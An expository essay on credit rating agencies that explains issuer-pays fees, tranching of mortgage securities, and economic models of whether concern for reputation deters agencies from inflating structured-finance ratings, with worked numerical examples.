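# Credit rating agencies and the failure of reputation to discipline structured-finance ratings

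## How credit ratings, issuer fees and structured securities work

A credit rating agency is a firm that publishes letter grades for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, puts their share at about 98% of all ratings and 90% of the industry's revenue. The issuer, which sells the security, normally pays for its grade. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, gives an agency a reason to be generous. The agencies long replied that they had a stronger reason to be accurate, because issuers pay for grades that investors trust and would stop paying if inflated grades destroyed that trust. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded tens of thousands of securities built from mortgages and other loans, many of which had carried the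 top grade. Economists have since tried to work out when concern for reputation keeps ratings accurate.

### What a rating states

S&P's scale starts at AAA and descends through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to C, with D for debt already in default. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps. Moody's uses a similar scale with slightly different labels (Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on). Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

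Vickie Tillman, who ran S&P's ratings business, told the US Senate that S&P assesses the likelihood, and sometimes the consequences, of default, "nothing more or less" (*Testimony of Vickie A. Tillman*, 2007). An S&P grade is not advice to buy, and it does not indicate whether the price is fair or whether the security suits a given investor. It also does not guarantee repayment, and Tillman said that AAA debts do default, although rarely. Moody's instead aims to estimate expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money that investors would then lose.

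In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) reproduce the default rates that Fitch derived from the history of corporate bonds. Over ten years, 0.19% of AAA bonds default, against 3.74% of BBB bonds, 10.18% of BB+ bonds and 27.67% of B bonds. The annual default rates for all ten investment grades fall between 0.02% and 0.75%. Telling an AAA bond from an AA bond therefore takes what the economists call a striking degree of precision.

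Whether an AAA rating meant the same thing on every kind of debt mattered a great deal, and the agencies' statements about this were hard to reconcile. They sometimes stressed that their ratings only rank securities from safer to riskier. A mere ranking within each market would give no grounds for comparing a mortgage security with a company's bond. But the agencies also claimed that their top ratings were comparable across markets. *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (Pagano and Volpin, 2010) quotes S&P telling investors in 2007 that an AAA corporate bond and an AAA securitised issue "should exhibit the same degree of credit quality". The chief executive of Moody's told the Senate subcommittee much the same about Moody's top rating. Investors had reason to believe this stronger claim.

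### From selling manuals to charging issuers

John Moody started the first bond-rating agency in 1909, for railroad bonds. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe it as combining the work of credit-reporting firms that sold subscribers information on the standing of businesses, a specialist railroad press, and investment bankers with inside knowledge. Moody's volume collected the data on each railroad and summarized the analysis in a single symbol. It sold well, and Poor's entered the business in 1916, followed by Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941.

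The agencies all earned their income by selling their ratings books to investors. After the crash of 1929, which the ratings had done little to anticipate, investors lost interest and the business stagnated for decades. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging issuers, partly because high-speed photocopiers let investors read the ratings without subscribing. By 2011, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) report that the Senate subcommittee cites, agencies using the issuer-pays model accounted for 99% of outstanding ratings.

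Tillman's defence of issuer-pays starts from the same problem, that ratings leak to investors who haven't paid for them. When issuers pay, everyone sees a rating at once and for free, so the whole market can scrutinise it. Tillman argues that if investors paid instead, subscriptions would have to be expensive, small investors would go without, and a black market in copied ratings would develop. This is a persuasive explanation of why investor-pays collapsed, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest in issuer-pays.

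The way agencies charged worsened that conflict. Jeon and Lovo quote the law professor John Coffee, who testified to Congress in 2008 that there were two separate fees. An issuer paid the first to consult the agency, which explained its model and indicated the likely rating. It paid the second for the rating itself, and only if it chose to go ahead. An issuer that disliked the likely rating could walk away, and investors would never learn that the agency had formed an opinion. The agency therefore collected the second fee only from issuers that were content with the rating it had indicated. Issuers could also solicit several agencies and publish the most favourable rating, a practice known as ratings shopping.

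Issuers of mortgage securities could often work out the rating without asking S&P. The agency licensed out the model it used to estimate losses on pools of home loans, and Tillman testified that the vast majority of those involved in issuing such securities had access to it and used it regularly. Tillman presented this as transparency, arguing that issuers who could not discuss a rating beforehand would keep proposing structures until they stumbled on one that worked. S&P also had internal barriers between ratings and revenue. Analysts did not negotiate fees, their pay did not depend on the revenue they brought in, and the staff who handled client relationships could not vote on ratings. These rules keep an individual analyst from selling a rating, but the firm still loses the fee when an issuer goes to another agency.

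### Rules that turned ratings into permits

Issuers had a further reason to want a high rating, because regulators had written ratings into law. In 1930 the Federal Reserve began to use ratings to evaluate the risk of banks' bond portfolios. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, required those banks to buy only bonds with what would now be investment-grade ratings from at least two rating manuals. In 1975 the SEC adopted its "net capital" rule, which required broker-dealers to write down the value of risky securities on their balance sheets, with smaller write-downs for securities with higher ratings.

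Such a rule needs a list of agencies whose ratings count, because otherwise any firm could issue AAA ratings. The SEC therefore created the category of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO) and included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. In the early 1980s it limited money market funds to securities with high ratings from at least two NRSROs. Other regulators also adopted the category. Insurance regulators penalised insurers for holding low-rated or unrated debt, and the international Basel II accord tied banks' capital requirements to ratings.

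Getting onto the list was hard. According to a history from the Mercatus Center, the SEC published no criteria for the designation and gave no reasons for granting or refusing it. It admitted four more firms over 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. Congress first defined the term in 2006, in an act that gave the SEC power to examine the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods.

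This history supports two different accounts of what an agency sells. On the traditional account, it sells credible information. An issuer with a sound bond cannot convince investors by saying so, since every issuer would say the same. The issuer therefore pays a firm that investors trust, and recovers the fee through a lower interest rate. On this account, investors' trust is the agency's main asset, and inflating ratings erodes it.

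The legal scholar Frank Partnoy proposed the rival account in 1999, arguing that an agency sells a "regulatory licence". A bank or insurer that buys investment-grade debt faces lower regulatory costs, so it will pay more for that debt even if it thinks the grade is worthless. In this account, an agency can be wrong repeatedly and still sell ratings as long as it keeps its NRSRO status.

If Partnoy is right, the threat of losing their reputation has little effect on the agencies. Jeon and Lovo cite in support of his view that the large agencies remained very powerful after the crisis destroyed their reputations. But the licence account does not easily explain why issuers structured most of each deal as AAA claims and very little of it as AA. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, point out that the rule for money market funds accepted any of the three highest rating categories,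 so an AA would have served those funds as well as an AAA. Basel II is a weak explanation too, because US banks did not yet have to apply it in mid-2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors treated AAA securities as riskless and looked no further, which is a form of the trust central to the reputation account.

Jeon and Lovo conclude that both accounts are partly true. This seems right, because a pension fund can need a rating to comply with its investment rules and also believe that the rating is accurate.

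### How pooling and tranching make safe claims from risky debts

Structured finance turns loans or bonds into securities with chosen levels of risk. An arranger, usually an investment bank, first places many debts in a separate legal entity. If it sold equal shares in this pool, known as pass-through securities, each share would be about as risky as the average loan. To create safer securities, the arranger divides the pool's payments into classes called tranches, with junior tranches taking losses first and senior tranches last.

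Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. An issuer pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, each promising $1. The junior claim defaults if either bond does, while the senior claim defaults only if both do.

The senior claim fails only when both bonds default, so its safety depends on how often their defaults coincide as well as on each bond's 10% default probability. If the defaults are independent, both bonds fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the senior claim is much safer than either bond. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. In general, if each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), which here is 1% + 9% × ρ.

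| Default correlation (ρ) | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two probabilities add up to 20% in every row, so tranching redistributes the pool's risk among investors without reducing it. Suppose an agency assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.1. Its estimate for the junior claim is off by only about a twentieth, a small error, but the highly rated senior claim is nearly twice as likely to fail as the agency thinks. The agency can make this mistake even if its estimate of each bond's default probability is exactly right.

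Judging whether many borrowers would default at the same time was a new problem for the agencies. They had gained their experience rating corporate bonds, and a firm can rate one company's bond without considering whether other companies would default too. Rating securities backed by home loans requires that judgment because a nationwide fall in house prices affects all the borrowers at once.

Larger pools strengthen the effect. With three independent bonds and three claims, the failure probabilities are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds. The arranger can also repeat the procedure by combining the junior claim from the two-bond pool, which fails 19% of the time, with an identical claim from another such pool. The senior claim on this new pool fails only if both junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time if all the bonds are independent.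 A security backed by other debt in this way is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and one backed by tranches of other CDOs is a "CDO-squared".

Coval and colleagues then simulate a case closer to market practice, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond is rated just below investment grade and has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. Investors recover half their money when a bond defaults, and the correlation within each pool is 0.2. The senior tranche, which makes up 88% of each pool, loses money only once losses pass 12% of the pool, and it is rated AAA. The middle tranche, which absorbs losses between 6% and 12%, barely qualifies as investment grade. When the 40 middle tranches are pooled and divided into new tranches, both the middle and senior tranches of the new pool are rated AAA. This last result assumes that bonds in different pools default independently.

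Even if the agency gets every default probability right, two securities with the same rating can carry different kinds of risk. A company's bond may default for reasons specific to the company, such as bad management or a failed product. Pooling averages out those risks and leaves a senior tranche exposed to a general slump. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should demand a much higher return for a security that fails mainly in the worst of times than for a corporate bond with the same rating.

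Pagano and Volpin give the example of GSAMP-Trust 2006-NC2, a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS, a structured security backed by home loans) that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2006. It held 3,949 subprime loans worth $881 million, and only 52% of the loans had full documentation of the borrower's income and assets. The deal had 17 tranches. Five were rated AAA and made up almost 80% of the total. Nine more were rated from AA+ to BBB−, two were just below investment grade, and the riskiest was unrated and never offered to the public.

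To rate such a deal, the agency used a model to estimate the pool's losses from the arranger's loan data, then calculated how much protection against losses each rating required. Most of that protection usually came from subordination, the share of the pool that must be lost before a given tranche loses anything. A rating committee then voted. If the arranger accepted the result, the agency published it. If not, the arranger could appeal.

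Tillman told the Senate that nothing about this was magic and gave a simple example. A pool of $1.3 million in subprime loans might support $1 million of AAA securities, or perhaps $1.2 million of BBB. The AAA investors lose nothing until losses exceed $300,000, about 23% of the pool. Subprime loans can therefore back an AAA security if this cushion is large enough, which the agency judges by estimating how large losses could be in a bad year.

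### Fees and growth up to 2007

The usual fee for rating a corporate bond was 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the sum borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. At the height of the market, S&P charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate an RMBS and $30,000 to $750,000 to rate a CDO, and a further $5,000 to $50,000 to monitor the security afterwards.

The larger difference was in volume. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 29 new structured tranches in 1983, 9,353 in 2000 and 47,055 in 2006. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2010 staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, against less than 1% of corporate issues. Pagano and Volpin quote the chief executive of Goldman Sachs as saying that in January 2008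 the world had 12 AAA companies and 64,000 AAA structured instruments.

Senator Carl Levin told a Senate hearing that the three agencies' combined revenue had doubled from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with most of it coming from complex products (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Over those years, structured finance rose from 36% to 49% of S&P's ratings revenue. At Moody's, it brought in 44% of revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from corporate bonds, the traditional business. Operating margins across the agencies averaged 53% from 2000 to 2007. By then, an agency that turned away structured deals would have given up close to half its ratings business.

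### The agencies' case that reputation restrains them

In September 2007, when the mortgage market was already in trouble, Tillman told the senators that "our reputation and our track record are the core of our business". Tillman said that inflating ratings to win fees would be "clearly against S&P's self-interest". Because S&P published its criteria, Tillman argued, the market would easily see any departure from them and S&P's ratings would immediately lose value.

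In support, Tillman argued that if S&P had inflated ratings to please issuers, it should have had to lower its mortgage ratings later, yet from 1994 to 2006 upgrades had outnumbered downgrades by about seven to one. Only 0.04% of all the RMBS S&P had ever rated AAA had defaulted, and only 1.09% of those rated BBB. S&P had also refused to rate some Canadian commercial paper that later became impossible to sell. In 2003, two Federal Reserve economists had found that agencies seemed to be guided by concern for their reputation, not by their clients' interests. Tillman (2006) had made a similar case from corporate ratings the year before. Between 2001 and 2005, 1.95% of the companies S&P rated investment grade had defaulted, against 24.36% of those it rated lower.

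The corporate record is better evidence than the mortgage figures because it covers a five-year period with many defaults. Issuance of mortgage securities had grown so fast that a large share of those counted were only a year or two old. Tillman conceded that loans made from late 2005 onwards were behaving very differently from earlier ones, and most of the securities built on those loans had not yet had time to default.

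People inside S&P made the same argument to one another, so it was not made only to persuade senators. An internal email of June 2005, included in the exhibits that accompany the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), discusses issuers who kept contesting the agency's criteria. The writer wanted S&P to tell these issuers that the criteria were not negotiable, and warned that bending the criteria to win a deal "is putting the entire S&P franchise at risk".

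## How an agency can profit by building a reputation and then inflating ratings

Tillman took it as obvious that an agency would lose more from investors' distrust than it could gain from an inflated rating. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) checked this in *Rating the raters* with a formal model of an agency that faces this choice repeatedly. They conclude that the defence holds only if a large enough fraction of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some probability that an agency that cares only about profit will inflate ratings. If its reputation is good enough, it inflates the rating of every bad deal it sees.

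### The players and the order of moves

Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, restates the model for a single agency. The main change is that the agency sets its own fee. The agency is either honest, and always reports the true quality of a deal, or opportunistic, and reports whatever will earn it the most over time. Outsiders cannot see which type it is, and its reputation, q, is the probability they assign to its being honest.

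Each period runs as follows:

1. An issuer arrives with a deal, which is good with probability g and bad otherwise. The issuer and the agency know which it is, but investors know only g.
2. The agency names its fee, and the issuer decides whether to ask for a rating.
3. The agency publishes a good rating or a bad one.
4. Investors decide whether to buy. If they buy, the issuer pays the agency. If they don't, the agency earns nothing.
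5. If the deal went ahead, investors find out whether it was good and revise their opinion of the agency.

The average deal is too poor for investors to buy without a rating, so only a good rating brings in money for the issuer or the agency. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) quotes Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, who described the business in much the same way, saying that the banks "pay only if [the rating agency] delivers the desired rating". In the model, this is the agency's only reason to lie. If it earned the same fee for either rating, it would gain nothing today by lying, which is why Mathis and colleagues propose a different way of paying agencies.

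In Lo's version, the argument holds even though investors are fully rational. They know that the agency may be opportunistic, work out how often such an agency would inflate ratings, and pay less for highly rated deals accordingly. Inflation still does harm, because some bad deals get funded and good issuers receive less than their deals are worth.

The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that the agency always knows the quality of the deal, so every inflated rating is a lie. A real agency could rate a senior tranche too highly because it assumed too little correlation between defaults, and believe the rating was correct. Some other models define reputation as the probability that the agency's information is accurate. In Jeon and Lovo's model of this kind, a sufficiently patient monopolist can rate truthfully until the public learns how accurate it is. A new entrant that must reach a certain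 reputation by a deadline cannot credibly promise to do the same.

### How investors revise their opinion of the agency

An opportunistic agency gives a bad deal a good rating with probability x, which investors cannot observe but can infer from the agency's incentives. They then update the agency's reputation using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a probability. The table shows Camanho and colleagues' results for a version in which bad deals always default and good deals occasionally do, with probability d. The last column illustrates the results for a starting reputation of 0.8, with half the deals good (g = 0.5), x = 0.5 and d = 0.05.

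| What investors see | New reputation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rating or a refusal to rate | q / (1 − x(1 − q)) | 0.89 |
| A good rating, outcome still unknown | gq / (g + (1 − g)(1 − q)x) | 0.73 |
| A good rating, then repayment | q | 0.80 |
| A good rating, then default | gdq / (gd + (1 − g)(1 − q)x) | 0.27 |

A good rating lowers the agency's reputation slightly at first, because opportunistic agencies give more of them. Repayment then proves that the deal was good, but this only returns the reputation to where it started, because both kinds of agency give good deals good ratings. A default damages the reputation greatly, although it doesn't prove that the agency is opportunistic if good deals sometimes default too.

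Under these rules, an agency's reputation rises above its starting point only when the agency turns down a deal. Honest agencies do this more often, so investors take a refusal as a sign of honesty. They can never check whether the refusal was justified, because an unfunded deal has no outcome to observe. Even a long run of highly rated deals that repay can't improve the agency's reputation, so it has to give up fees to do so.

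### Today's fee against future income

The trade-off is easiest to see if good deals never default. Every lie is then discovered and proves that the agency is opportunistic. Investors expect such an agency to give every deal a good rating, so its ratings carry no information. Deals with those ratings do not sell, and nobody pays the agency for more of them.

An opportunistic agency with a bad deal can therefore refuse it and keep its future income, or lie and collect the fee today but earn nothing afterward. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar received next period, and let V be the value next period of the agency's future business. Lying is more profitable whenever the fee is larger than δV.

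Now suppose that the agency never lies and that investors trust its ratings completely. It collects a fee f each time a good deal arrives, or gf per period on average. A dollar in every future period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore worth keeping up only if

f ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × gf.

The fee cancels from both sides, leaving δ(1 + g) ≥ 1. This is Lo's condition for an agency never to lie in a model where complex deals are its only business. If the condition fails, the agency lies with positive probability whatever its reputation.

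Because the fee cancels out, a more valuable rating business does not by itself make an agency more honest. If all fees double, the agency has twice as much to lose but also gains twice as much from each lie. The S&P employee who worried about putting the whole franchise at risk was right that it was worth a great deal, but the deals that tempted the agency to risk it were also worth a great deal.

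Income from simpler products breaks this symmetry. Suppose that the agency also earns R per period from other business, such as rating ordinary corporate bonds, and would lose that too if investors caught it lying. The condition becomes

f ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (R + gf).

Income from other business, R, raises what the agency stands to lose but not what it gains from a lie. This is why Mathis and colleagues' conclusion depends so much on the mix of an agency's income.

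### An illustration of the income an agency needs to stay honest

In this invented example, half of all complex deals are bad, the discount factor is 0.6, investors discover every lie, and a discovered lie ends all the agency's income. Since 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the agency stays honest only if f ≤ 1.5(R + 0.5f), which simplifies to R ≥ f/6. At that minimum, the agency expects to earn f/6 per period from other business and f/2 from complex deals, so other business makes up a quarter of its expected income.

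With a fee of $120,000, the agency needs at least $20,000 per period from elsewhere for refusing a bad deal to be as profitable as lying. If it earns exactly that, its future income is worth 1.5 × ($20,000 + $60,000), or $120,000, and it is indifferent between the two. If it earns $50,000 elsewhere, its future income is worth $165,000, so it refuses bad deals. If it earns $5,000, its future income is worth $97,500, which is less than the fee, so it lies.

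Suppose the other income stays at $20,000 while the fee for complex deals doubles to $240,000. The agency's future income is now worth $210,000, far more than before, but it can earn $240,000 by lying. An agency that was barely willing to be honest now inflates its ratings because its complex business has outgrown the rest, not because it has become greedier or less patient.

A temporary boom can have the same effect. The agency with $50,000 of other income is honest when the fee is $120,000. If the fee rises to $180,000 for one period, the agency lies, because the fee exceeds the $165,000 that its future is worth. The economists Bar-Isaac and Shapiro study how the value of reputation changes over the business cycle and find that ratings are less accurate in booms. The effect is stronger when conditions tend to return to normal than when they persist. This fits the example, since a lasting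 boom would also raise the future fees that the agency loses by lying.

The required share of other income is 1 − gδ/(1 − δ), and it is very sensitive to both numbers.

| Discount factor (δ) | 30% of deals good | 50% of deals good | 70% of deals good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 25% | none |
| 0.7 | 30% | none | none |

An agency needs more outside income when more of the deals are bad, because honesty then means turning away more business. It also needs more when it is less patient. A discount factor of 0.6 would be very low if a period were one year, since a dollar next year would be worth only 60 cents today. It is more plausible if a period is the time an inflated rating takes to come to light, because at 5% interest a dollar received in ten years is worth about 61 cents today.

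We can't tell from these thresholds whether the real agencies had reached the point where inflating ratings would be profitable. In 2007 about half of S&P's ratings revenue still came from outside structured finance. With a discount factor of 0.6 and half the deals good, an agency with that mix would rate honestly by a comfortable margin. At 0.5 it would only just remain honest, and if fewer deals were good it would inflate. The model supports only the claim that the incentive to inflate grew as structured finance took a larger share of revenue. Mathis and colleagues cite the rising proportion of subprime RMBS with AAA ratings as support, though that rise could also have other causes.

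### Why a better reputation can lead to more inflation

Mathis and colleagues find that when an agency's other income is too small, it is least careful when its reputation is excellent, even though it then has the most to lose. Lo's equations make the reason fairly clear.

An opportunistic agency that investors distrust inflates ratings only some of the time. If investors expected it to inflate the rating of every bad deal, its good ratings would be nearly worthless and would earn only a tiny fee. The agency would rather refuse a bad deal, because investors would think only an honest agency would do so. But if investors expected it never to inflate, they would trust its good ratings completely, the fee would be high, and the agency would profit by lying. The only consistent outcome is that it inflates just often enough for the fee from lying to equal the value of the reputation it would gain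 by refusing.

As an agency's reputation improves, investors pay more for securities it rates highly, so the agency earns more from each inflated rating. Refusing a bad deal still raises its reputation, but it has less left to gain, because reputation is measured as a probability and cannot exceed 1. Past a certain point, the fee for an inflated rating exceeds anything the agency could later earn from a perfect reputation, and an opportunistic agency inflates every time.

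The table continues the illustration for an agency with no other income. f is the fee a fully trusted rating would earn. The actual fee is proportional to how far a good rating raises investors' confidence in the deal above their initial 50%. The figures come from solving Lo's equations under these assumptions.

| Reputation | Fee for a good rating | Chance that an opportunistic agency inflates a bad deal | Reputation after refusing a bad deal |
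|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.46f | 50% | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | 0.54f | 52% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.63f | 57% | 0.78 |
| 0.78 | 0.73f | 70% | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | 0.86f | 100% | 1 |

Ratings from well-regarded agencies are still more reliable on average, and investors are right to pay more for them. At a reputation of 0.92, there is only an 8% chance that the agency is opportunistic, so it gives a bad deal a good rating about 8% of the time. At 0.27, it does so about 37% of the time. But if a well-regarded agency is opportunistic, nothing restrains it from inflating ratings any longer.

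In this illustration, an opportunistic agency that starts with a reputation of 0.27 has only about a 3% chance of reaching 0.92, because it must refuse four bad deals in a row. Agencies slowly building a reputation and then exploiting it is therefore unlikely, on its own, to explain why three large agencies inflated ratings at about the same time.

This account becomes more plausible when combined with the change in agencies' income. While an agency earns enough from other business, it refuses every bad deal, even if it is opportunistic. Investors then can't tell opportunistic agencies from honest ones, so an agency that began with a good reputation keeps it. If complex products later grow until the other income is no longer enough to keep an opportunistic agency honest, its reputation is already high enough that it inflates the rating of every bad deal. A boom in structured finance could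 bring several agencies to this point at the same time.

### Exposure, collapse and rebuilding

Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, describe the pattern in Mathis and colleagues' model as "cycles of confidence". The agency first builds its reputation by reporting truthfully, then exploits it by selling inflated ratings. Defaults follow, and the agency loses the reputation that made those ratings valuable.

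The cycle can start again only if some of the agency's reputation survives the collapse. In Lo's version none does, because one exposed lie proves that the agency is opportunistic and ends its business for good. If good deals sometimes default, however, investors cannot be sure that a default means the agency lied. In the earlier illustration, a default on a highly rated deal cut the agency's reputation from 0.80 to 0.27. If the agency still inflated half of its bad deals on average, four refusals in a row would raise its reputation to 0.85, and it could then sell inflated ratings at a high price again.

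Jeon and Lovo trace the structure of the model to Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque's 1992 article "Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets", which concerns insiders and financial "gurus". A guru with private information can move prices by making a misleading announcement, but only as long as people believe the guru. Because even an honest guru's information is sometimes wrong, the public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so the guru can mislead people repeatedly. Rating agencies are in a similar position, except that they profit from issuers' fees instead of trading. The threat of exposure is even weaker when inflated ratings seldom lead to visible defaults.

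### Building a reputation with unpaid ratings

In the models described so far, an agency can build its reputation only by giving up a fee. Fulghieri and colleagues add a cheaper way, which is to publish unsolicited ratings that the issuer did not request or pay for. These were common for corporate debt. They made up about 22% of new US ratings between 1994 and 1998, by one estimate, and about 10% of S&P's ratings from 2004 to 2011, according to its own data.

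Fulghieri and colleagues suggest two reasons why an agency would publish ratings of issuers that refuse to pay for them. First, the threat of an unfavourable unsolicited rating makes issuers willing to pay more for a favourable one. Second, issuing an unfavourable rating shows investors that the agency has resisted the temptation to sell a better one, which improves its reputation. The two reasons reinforce each other, because issuers have reason to believe a threat that the agency gains from carrying out.

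The paper describes how Moody's treated Hannover Re, a German insurer. Hannover's former chief financial officer, Herbert Haas, recalled a Moody's official saying in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover refused, and within weeks Moody's published an unsolicited rating one notch below S&P's. Over the next two years, Moody's lowered its rating of the company's debt twice while still trying to sell its services. In March 2003 it cut the rating by another three notches, and Hannover's shares fell 10%. S&P and A.M. Best, which Hannover paid, continued to rate it highly.

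Unsolicited ratings are lower on average than paid ones, but that alone doesn't show that agencies punish companies for refusing to pay. In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, strong companies buy favourable ratings and weaker ones don't, so unsolicited ratings are lower but still accurate. If agencies were punishing companies, a company with an unsolicited rating should later do better than one that paid for the same grade. If the ratings are accurate, the two should do equally well.

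In this model, the practice always raises the agency's profits, but it can either lower or raise rating standards. Standards fall when the threat lets the agency charge much higher fees, because each inflated rating then earns more. If fees rise only a little, the reputation gained from an honest low rating matters more, and standards become stricter.

### Whether exposure costs an agency its other income

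The claim that other income keeps an agency honest assumes that investors who catch it lying about a complex product will also stop relying on its other ratings, which they might not do. If an agency caught lying about a CDO loses only its CDO business, R drops out of the calculation. In the illustration, the agency would then stay honest only if f ≤ 0.75f, which is impossible however much it earns from corporate bonds.

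If exposure destroys half of the agency's other income, that income must make up at least 40% of the total to keep the agency honest, compared with 25% if exposure destroys all of it. If exposure destroys only a fifth, the requirement rises to 62.5%. A large corporate-bond business therefore restrains an agency only to the extent that a scandal elsewhere would damage that business.

The damage might spread to an agency's other ratings because honesty, in the model, is a trait of the whole agency, so a lie about one product shows investors that it would lie about another if that paid. But investors could reasonably decide that it doesn't pay to lie about ordinary bonds, and keep using those ratings as long as they hold up. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, notes that the agencies did a decent job of rating bonds while failing across a whole class of structured products, and argues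 that investors can check bond ratings in a way they can't check structured ones. An investor with decades of bond defaults to consult has good grounds for treating the two kinds of rating separately. The regulatory demand for ratings would also survive a scandal.

The large agencies kept their power after the crisis, which fits this objection better than a version of the model in which exposure destroys an agency. If managers had expected to keep that power, the fear of losing their other income would have restrained them much less than that income's share of revenue suggests. Nobody can be sure they did expect it, since no earlier failure had been on the same scale.

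An agency may also be able to recover without becoming stricter. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, study how S&P responded after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage-backed securities. Agencies in the models above regain trust by turning down bad deals, but S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies and recovered some of the lost business over the same period. Because the damage came from a procedural mistake rather than an exposed lie, the case does not show how investors would respond to deliberate inflation. But it suggests that an agency in need of business may try to win back the issuers who hire it before it wins back investors.

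## Why rare defaults weaken reputation

The fee calculations above assume that investors discover every inflated rating. But an AAA-rated security can go years without defaulting whether or not it deserved the grade, so investors may never discover many inflated ratings. In *Believe Only What You See*, Mahmoud Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, studies how this affects an agency's honesty, using two models of an agency that rates a new project every period.

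### When nobody can check a rating

As in Lo's model, the issuer and the agency know whether a project is good or bad, and investors don't. In this model, however, either kind can default, though bad ones default more often. Investors lend more to projects they believe are good, and the agency takes a percentage of the loan, so it earns more from a good rating. Everyone in the model knows that the agency cares only about money.

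In the first model, nobody ever learns whether a project was good or bad. Elamin proves that investors then cannot be reliably informed in every period, however patient the agency is. If they were, they would believe every good rating, whatever had happened before. The agency would then expect the same future income after a default as after a repayment, so it would lose nothing by calling a bad project good.

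Investors could instead abandon the agency the first time one of its highly rated projects defaults. This can keep the agency honest for a while, but good projects sometimes default too, so investors eventually abandon an honest agency for bad luck and have no useful ratings from then on. A very patient agency would even rate good projects as bad, because every good rating puts its future at risk. Investors can avoid this by forgiving some defaults at random, which also makes the honest period last longer, but it still ends. The proof therefore rules out permanent honesty, though unverifiable ratings can still be useful for a time.

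In the second model, everyone learns the project's true quality with a fixed probability p after investors have lent. Investors now abandon the agency only when they catch it lying, so an honest agency is safe from bad luck. Two results follow:

- For any p above zero, the agency can be honest in every period if it is patient enough.
- An agency below a certain level of patience lies even if exposure is certain. Above that level, honesty requires p to exceed a minimum, which falls as the agency becomes more patient.

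Elamin argues that p is high for ordinary bonds and low for structured securities. A company's bond is a claim on the whole company, and outside analysts can study the company's accounts and judge for themselves. A structured security depends on one pool of loans, which the prospectus often described only in general terms, and such securities had no long performance record. p can also represent investors' confidence in whoever checks the rating, so a critic whom few investors believe adds little to p.

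### The fee example with imperfect detection

In the earlier fee example, the agency's discount factor was 0.6 and half of the complex deals were good. If investors recognise a false rating only with probability p, the agency still collects the whole fee f from a lie but loses its future income only with that probability. Honesty now requires

f ≤ 1.5p(R + 0.5f),

where R is again its income per period from other business. At p = 0.2 this becomes f ≤ 0.3R + 0.15f, so R must be at least 2.83f. Complex deals bring in 0.5f per period on average, which means that other business has to supply 85% of the agency's expected income, up from 25% when investors catch every lie.

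| Chance that investors recognise a false rating (p) | Other income needed per period if the fee is $120,000 | Share of expected income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 25% |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | $340,000 | 85% |
| 0.1 | $740,000 | 92.5% |

An agency with half its income from other business, roughly S&P's position in 2007, would stay honest in this example only if it expected investors to catch at least two lies in three. Rare defaults also tend to delay exposure, which makes the loss of future income matter less. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 while p is 0.2, the required share of income from other business rises to 90%.

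### Is it verification or reputation that keeps an agency honest?

Elamin uses these results to criticise Mathis and colleagues. In their basic model, bad projects always default and good ones always repay, so default exposes every inflated rating. Elamin argues that this exposure keeps their agency honest, and that their focus on reputation is misplaced. In Elamin's second model, the agency can be honest even though nobody thinks it might be the honest type, so it has no reputation in Mathis and colleagues' sense. Elamin also points out that in an extension of their model, where outcomes no longer reveal the project's quality, the agency always lies.

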